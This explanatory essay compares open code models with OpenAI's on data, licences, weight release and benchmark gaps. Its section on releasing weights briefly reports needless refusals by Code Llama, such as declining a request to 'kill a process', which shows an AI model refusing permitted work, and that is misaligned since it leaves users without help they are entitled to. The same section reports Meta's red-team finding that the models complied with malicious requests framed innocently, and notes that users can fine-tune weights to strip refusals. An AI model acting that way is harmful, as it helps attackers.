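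Guo and colleagues write that training on repositories significantly improved the model's ability to work across files. Their own experiment shows a small effect. They used CrossCodeEval, a benchmark in which the model completes code that depends on another file, and gave the model relevant excerpts from the rest of the repository. These are the shares of completions that exactly matched the original, in per cent, for the 6.7-billion-parameter model:

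| Training data | Python | Java | TypeScript | C# |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single files | 16.0 | 16.6 | 13.2 | 14.5 |
| Whole repositories | 16.1 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 |

The experiment may understate the benefit of training on whole repositories, because it limited the input to 2,048 tokens, with at most 512 from other files. These limits leave the model little cross-file context to use.

### How much fill-in-the-middle training to use

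Both companies trained models to fill gaps in code, as BigCode had done with StarCoder, but they disagreed about how often to rearrange the training files. DeepSeek tested this by training versions of its 1.3-billion-parameter model on the Python part of its data. It moved the middle part of each file to the end in none, half or all of the files, depending on the version. For another version, it applied masked span prediction, which hides several passages of a file at once, to half of the files.

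The model trained only on files with the middle part moved was the best at restoring a missing line and the worst at ordinary completion. Moving the middle part in half of the files also worked better than masked span prediction. Guo and colleagues chose this 50% rate as a compromise, since programmers need a model that can do both tasks.

Meta used a fill-in-the-middle rate of 90% for its two smaller models, which lowered their scores only slightly. Averaged over several tests, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.6 points lower than a version without this training, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 1.1 points lower. This is compatible with DeepSeek's finding, because a model still sees some files in their normal order at 90% but sees none at 100%. DeepSeek did not test any rate between 50% and 100%, so its experiment doesn't show that 50% is the best choice. Meta left the training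 out of its 34-billion-parameter model but included it in the 70-billion-parameter model because users often asked for it.

### What the companies disclosed about their data

Rozière and colleagues describe Code Llama's code data as publicly available and near-deduplicated. They give its size and the number of training passes over it, but do not name the repositories or explain how they chose them. Guo and colleagues disclose more about DeepSeek-Coder's data, which came from public GitHub repositories created before February 2023. They list the volume and number of files for each of 87 languages. They also give their filtering rules, which are adapted from StarCoder's and cut the data to about a third of its original size. They then used a "quality model" to remove code that was hard to read or badly organized, but do not explain how it worked.

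DeepSeek's list of borrowed rules includes neither BigCode's licence filter nor its opt-out, and Rozière and colleagues mention neither in describing their dataset. This does not prove that Meta ignored licences. DeepSeek, however, describes its data preparation step by step, and would probably have mentioned a licence filter if it had used one. Most public repositories have no licence that BigCode could detect, so a dataset collected without a licence filter would include a lot of code that nobody had given permission to copy. Programmers who had withdrawn their code from The Stack had no assurance that Meta or DeepSeek would leave it out.

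Meta had been more careful a few months earlier with its first LLaMA model, for which it limited its GitHub data to projects under the Apache, BSD and MIT licences. *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) also described the data sources in enough detail for a group of outside organizations to attempt a copy of the dataset, called RedPajama, as the programmer Simon Willison reported. Code Llama's one-paragraph description of its data is not detailed enough for anyone to do the same.

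DeepSeek was no more open about the data behind its next code model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2. The European Open Source AI Index lists that data as proprietary. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models noted in its December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* that the company had not disclosed the name of its web crawler, which website owners would need in order to block it.

### The licences and the term "open source"

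Code Llama has the same licence as Llama 2. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* lets people use, change and share the model free of charge, including in commercial products, with some unusual conditions:

- A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users just before Llama 2's release must ask Meta for permission, which Meta may refuse.
- Nobody may use the model or its output to improve another large language model, except Llama 2 and its derivatives.
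- Users must follow a list of banned uses, which includes malware, military work and the operation of critical infrastructure.
- Meta can end the agreement with anyone who breaks it, and they must then delete the model.

The user threshold affects very few companies. Fortune (2023) named Snapchat, with 750 million users, as one of the competitors it seemed to exclude. The ban on improving other models matters more to researchers, because training one model on another's output is a common technique, which Meta used for the exercises above. Under another clause, anyone who sues Meta claiming that the model or its output infringes their rights loses their licence to use it. This clause is relevant to programmers whose code may be in the training data.

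DeepSeek (2023) wrote its own licence, dated 23 October 2023. It has no user threshold, and its copyright grant is irrevocable. It bans certain uses, including any military use and fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. It does not name malware, which is surprising for a code model, but it does ban illegal use in general. People may train other models on DeepSeek-Coder's output, but the licence counts those models as derivatives, and the same bans apply to them. As with StarCoder's OpenRAIL-M, anyone who shares the model must pass the restrictions on. The licence also warns that the model may contain personal information and copyrighted works, and makes users responsible for handling them lawfully, which they can hardly do without knowing whose works these are.

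Neither licence is permissive in the way that MIT or Apache 2.0 is, though both papers call their licences permissive. Meta and DeepSeek also promoted Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, respectively, as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of the term, objected to Meta's use of it in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*, accusing the company of confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". Under the organization's definition, a licence may not discriminate against groups of people or fields of work, so DeepSeek's licence doesn't qualify either, because it bans military use.

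The organization argues that nobody can predict what a technology will be good for. The Linux kernel ended up in medical devices and rockets because its licence did not exclude them, whereas Meta's bans could block useful work on power grids or controlled drugs. Even a rule to obey the law causes trouble where laws conflict or are unjust. Amanda Brock, head of the industry group OpenUK, agreed that the licence was not an approved one but still welcomed Llama 2 as "a significant release of Open Technology", as quoted in Slashdot's *Meta's Newly Released Large Language Model Llama-2 Is Not Open Source*. The distinction may make no practical difference to a small company that wants a programming assistant, but it matters more to someone who plans to build on the model for years and does not want to depend on Meta's approval.

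This argument was about licences, but a model can have an ideal licence while its training remains secret. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI, which also covers training. Its guidance now reserves the term "open source weights" for weights that come with the code that produced them and information about the data. According to InfoQ (2024), that information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot legally share.

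Code Llama and DeepSeek-Coder do not meet the definition of open-source AI, because of both their licences and their unreleased training data. In its slides, the OSPO Alliance (2025), a group that promotes open source within organizations, says Llama does not comply and lists StarCoder as an example of open-source AI. StarCoder's data and code fit the definition much better, but its licence also bans certain uses, so its place on the list is debatable. In *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, the Open Source Initiative complained that Meta was still calling Llama 3 open source, under terms that now excluded people in the European Union.

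### The risk of releasing weights

The main argument against releasing weights is that nobody can take them back. BigCode had conceded this about StarCoder. OpenAI can close the account of someone it finds using its service to write malware, and it can replace a dangerously flawed model for everyone. Meta can order a user to delete Code Llama, but it can't check whether they did. Users can also train a downloaded model further until it stops refusing requests.

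Meta argued in *Introducing Code Llama, an AI Tool for Coding* (2023) that releasing the weights makes models safer because the whole community can evaluate them, find problems and fix them. Outsiders can examine a downloaded model more thoroughly than one behind an API, which its maker can change or withdraw in the middle of a study. But a fix does not reach the copies that people already have, and it is hard to trace a fault to its cause without the training data.

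Another argument for open weights is that if only a few companies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. Brock called Llama 2 a step towards moving AI "from the hands of the few to the many". Meta's licence only partly does this, since it stops people from using the model to build a rival. DeepSeek's licence does more to spread control because the company cannot revoke it at will.

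Released weights cannot be recalled, and how much this matters depends on how much harm a model makes possible beyond what people could do without it. Meta put this question to 25 employees, including specialists in malware and offensive security, who tried to get harmful output from Code Llama's instruct models. The models refused openly malicious requests but could comply when a request also had an innocent reading. Several specialists doubted that this added much danger. They said that malicious code is already easy to find and that writing it is not usually what holds an attacker back. One worried that a model could help unskilled people improve a harmful script through repeated attempts. The testers also found a few needless refusals, for example when someone asked how to "kill a process", which means stopping a running program.

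Meta also compared the models with ChatGPT on prompts that asked for malicious code, and Code Llama's answers scored as safer. However, an automatic scorer from Llama 2 graded the answers, and Code Llama's instruct models had trained on answers that a Llama 2 scorer helped select, so the comparison probably favored them. The specialists' opinions are better evidence, although the specialists all worked for Meta, which wanted to release the model. They were also judging the models of 2023, so their reassurance does not apply to stronger models, whose weights would be just as impossible to recall after release.

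## How far the open models trailed closed ones

Each of the four groups compared its models with OpenAI's on HumanEval, but they chose different OpenAI models and ran the test differently. These are the pass@1 scores from the four papers, in per cent:

| Open model | Released | Score | OpenAI models in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, 16.1B | March 2022 | 29.3 | Codex 12B 28.8; code-cushman-001 33.5; code-davinci-001 39.0; code-davinci-002 47.0 |
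| StarCoder, 15.5B | May 2023 | 33.6 | code-cushman-001 33.5; code-davinci-002 45.9 |
| Code Llama - Python, 34B | August 2023 | 53.7 | code-cushman-001 33.5; GPT-3.5 48.1; GPT-4 67.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, 33B | November 2023 | 79.3 | code-cushman-001 33.5; GPT-3.5-Turbo 76.2; GPT-4 84.1 |

Models whose names begin with "code-" are versions of Codex that OpenAI served through its API. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are general models. ChatGPT launched with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

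### Which Codex the open models matched

BigCode had set out to match Codex, but whether open models did so depended on the version of Codex. On HumanEval, CodeGen scored half a point more than the Codex of the 2021 paper, but 4 points less than code-cushman-001 and almost 18 less than code-davinci-002. StarCoder scored 0.1 points more than code-cushman-001, which is a tie because one problem is worth 0.6 points. It scored 12 points less than code-davinci-002.

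Li and colleagues claim only that StarCoder matches or beats code-cushman-001, which they describe as a 12-billion-parameter model and the first one behind Copilot. That is a fair comparison for a model with 15.5 billion parameters, especially since they list code-davinci-002 at 175 billion. But someone choosing a programming assistant would compare StarCoder with the best model available, which by then was GPT-4. It had come out seven weeks earlier and is missing from the paper's HumanEval comparison. OpenAI reported a HumanEval score for GPT-4 that was twice StarCoder's.

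### The gap in points and in months

Each open model trailed the best OpenAI score in the table at the time of its release. The gap grew from about 18 points for CodeGen to about 33 for StarCoder, then shrank to about 13 for Code Llama and about 5 for DeepSeek-Coder.

The gap can also be measured in time. For each OpenAI score, this table gives the first model from the four groups that reached it:

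| OpenAI score | Available from | First reached by | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 12B, 28.8 | July 2021 (paper) | CodeGen, March 2022 | 8 months |
| code-cushman-001, 33.5 | 2021 | StarCoder, May 2023 | 17 to 23 months |
| code-davinci-002, 47.0 | Spring 2022 | Code Llama, August 2023 | about 17 months |
| GPT-3.5, 48.1 | November 2022 | Code Llama, August 2023 | 9 months |
| GPT-4, 67.0 | March 2023 | DeepSeek-Coder, November 2023 | 8 months |

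Other groups trained StarCoder and Code Llama further and released the resulting models, so an open model may have reached a given score earlier than the table shows.

An open model could be close to a closed one in points but far behind in months, or the reverse, because closed models did not improve at a steady rate. OpenAI's best score rose by only 1 point from code-davinci-002 to GPT-3.5, which took about eight months, and then by 19 points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took less than four. An open model that matched code-davinci-002 would therefore have been only 1 point behind GPT-3.5, but about eight months behind it. The gap in points also has to shrink as scores approach 100%, even if the stronger model's lead on harder tasks is still growing.

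### Closed models with two different scores

The last row of the second table is doubtful. Meta copied its scores for GPT-3.5 (48.1) and GPT-4 (67.0) from OpenAI's report. DeepSeek ran the models itself and got higher scores for GPT-3.5-Turbo (76.2) and GPT-4 (84.1). The two GPT-3.5 scores differ by 28 points, nearly as much as CodeGen's score.

Which models are ahead depends on whose figures are used. DeepSeek-Coder beats GPT-4 by 12 points on OpenAI's figures but trails it by 5 on DeepSeek's, by which none of the four groups caught GPT-4 in 2023. Code Llama - Python leads GPT-3.5 by almost 6 points on OpenAI's figures and trails it by more than 22 on DeepSeek's.

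Open base models scored about the same with DeepSeek's test script as in their developers' own tests, so the script was probably not unusually lenient. The 34-billion-parameter Code Llama scored 48.2%, compared with 48.8% in Meta's test, and StarCoderBase scored 31.7%, compared with 30.4% in BigCode's. OpenAI may have improved the models behind its service in the meantime, or DeepSeek may have used a prompt that suited chat models better. Guo and colleagues ran every model with the same script, so their figures are the better measure of the gap in points at the end of 2023. But the GPT-4 they tested may not have been the GPT-4 of March, which makes the figures unreliable for estimating the gap in months.

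Open models' scores also depend on the prompt. Rozière and colleagues list StarCoder at 33.6% on HumanEval with the ordinary prompt and 40.8% with a different one, a gain larger than the gap between code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001. The second prompt lowered StarCoder's score on MBPP, the other set of short Python tasks, from 52.7% to 49.5%.

Small changes in format can change the result of a close comparison. Li and colleagues also ran HumanEval with slightly reformatted prompts and three problems left out, and code-cushman-001 fell from 33.5% to 30.7%. StarCoder's score is the same in both comparisons, so the tie in the main table is probably between StarCoder on the new prompts and code-cushman-001 on the old ones. When both models were given the new prompts, StarCoder led by about 3 points.

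### Base models beside instruct models

DeepSeek's 79.3% comes from an instruct model, whereas CodeGen, StarCoder and Code Llama - Python are base models. DeepSeek's base model of the same size scored 56.1%, only 2 points more than Code Llama - Python, though the latter had extra training on Python. Most of the jump in the last row of the first table therefore came from instruction training, which used only 2 billion tokens.

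It is unclear what the model learned from those 2 billion tokens. Its HumanEval score rose by 23 points but its MBPP score by only 4, from 66.0% to 70.0%. As with Meta's exercises, the model may have learned the expected format, which would help less on MBPP because DeepSeek's prompts included worked examples for that test but not for HumanEval. The instruction data may also have contained exercises much like HumanEval's. Guo and colleagues describe this data in only a sentence or two, too little to tell which explanation is right.

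Instruction training did not always raise HumanEval scores. When Meta instruction-trained the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama, its score fell from 48.8% to 41.5%. The 70-billion-parameter instruct model, released in January 2024, scored 67.8%, just above the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4.

Meta also had a better model in 2023 than any Code Llama it released that year. The paper reports 62.2% for Unnatural Code Llama, a 34-billion-parameter variant that Meta did not offer for download. Releasing it would have cut the gap to OpenAI's figure for GPT-4 from 13 points to 5. The gap between open and closed models thus reflects what companies chose to release as well as what they could build.

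### Test problems in the training data

Like BigCode, DeepSeek searched its main training data for copies of test problems. It dropped any code that shared a run of ten words with a problem from HumanEval or MBPP, but this filter still lets reworded copies through. Guo and colleagues do not mention a similar search of the instruction data.

Nobody outside OpenAI can search the training data of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for benchmark problems. Leaked problems could have inflated the scores of both open and closed models, so it is unclear whether they widened or narrowed the measured gap.

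### Harder tests

HumanEval would be a limited test even if no problem had leaked. Li and colleagues say its short puzzles do not represent the code most programmers write, and a wrong program can pass because each problem has so few tests.

The data-science problems in DS-1000 come closer to ordinary work because they require libraries such as NumPy and Pandas. These are the pass@1 scores, in per cent. Li and colleagues measured the first three models, and Guo and colleagues the last two:

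| Model | HumanEval | DS-1000 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Mono, 16.1B | 29.3 | 11.7 |
| code-cushman-001 | 33.5 | 18.1 |
| StarCoder | 33.6 | 26.0 |
| Code Llama, 34B | 48.2 | 34.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Base, 33B | 56.1 | 40.2 |

CodeGen was close to code-cushman-001 on HumanEval but solved only about two thirds as many DS-1000 problems. StarCoder tied code-cushman-001 on HumanEval and clearly beat it on DS-1000. On ODEX, another benchmark that uses many libraries, StarCoder solved 44.7% of the English-language problems and code-davinci-001 solved 33.6%, although code-davinci-001 did better on HumanEval. StarCoder therefore compares better with early Codex models than its HumanEval score suggests, and CodeGen compares worse. The paper did not test GPT-4 on these benchmarks, so the results don't show how either model compares with it.

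The results also varied by programming language. On a translation of HumanEval into Julia, StarCoderBase scored 21% and code-cushman-001 under 2%. On the Ruby translation, code-cushman-001 scored 29% and StarCoderBase 17%.

Code can pass tests and still be unsafe to use. Li and colleagues gave several models 40 programming tasks in which a particular security flaw is easy to introduce, and sampled 25 programs for each. Open and closed models did about equally badly. Among the programs that were valid code, 40% of those from StarCoderBase had the flaw, compared with 43% from CodeGen-Multi, also an open model, and 42% from the closed code-cushman-001.

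For DeepSeek-Coder, the most useful comparison is one that Guo and colleagues built from programming contests on the website LeetCode. They took 180 problems from July 2023 to January 2024, most of them too recent for the models to have seen, and wrote 100 tests for each. The instruct models solved these shares, in per cent:

| Model | Easy (45) | Medium (91) | Hard (44) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
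| Code Llama - Instruct, 34B | 24.4 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct, 33B | 57.8 | 22.0 | 9.1 | 27.8 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 23.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 73.3 | 31.9 | 25.0 | 40.6 |

DeepSeek-Coder still beat GPT-3.5-Turbo overall, so memorized answers don't fully explain its HumanEval result. But GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4, led it by 13 points, whereas GPT-4 had led by 5 on HumanEval. GPT-3.5-Turbo also solved 7 of the hard problems to DeepSeek-Coder's 4, though with numbers that small the order could easily have been reversed. DeepSeek-Coder did significantly narrow the gap to GPT-4 compared with Code Llama, as the paper states, but its near-parity with GPT-4 on HumanEval did not hold up here.

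Guo and colleagues warn that GPT-4-Turbo and DeepSeek-Coder may also have seen some of the LeetCode problems in training. They noticed that both models did better on the July and August contests than on later ones. DeepSeek's main code data came from repositories created before February 2023, but it could include files added later, depending on when DeepSeek downloaded the repositories. The paper gives no date for the instruction data.

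### The gap since 2023

BigCode followed with StarCoder2 in 2024, and DeepSeek with DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Recent measurements of the gap mostly use general models and combine many tests into one index, so they do not directly continue the HumanEval figures.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Raschka counts back from the day an open model's weights came out to the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. A figure taken on release day is therefore always the smallest.

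This method also shows a smaller gap between open and closed models than the table of months above. Code Llama - Python scored 53.7%, and the first OpenAI model to score at least that was GPT-4, released five months before it. Raschka's method therefore puts Code Llama - Python five months behind, even though it scored 13 points lower than GPT-4 and had taken nine months to catch up with GPT-3.5.

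*Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, a gap the group compares to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap looks wider in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compares models on a version of the index built from security tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

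Raschka estimated a lag of three months and Epoch AI six to seven, partly because the two measured different open models at different times, and not only because one looked at general ability and the other at cybersecurity. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public when Epoch AI made its comparison. Government tests gave mixed results. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, puts the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025 but as capable in cybersecurity as one from February 2026, which puts it closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall.

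Public test questions may still make the gap between open and closed models look smaller than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. This would be expected if makers of open models had trained more heavily on public questions or similar problems, though the two groups of tests may differ in other ways. Raschka points to another bias in the same direction, since companies may have had closed models with these scores for some time before they released any.
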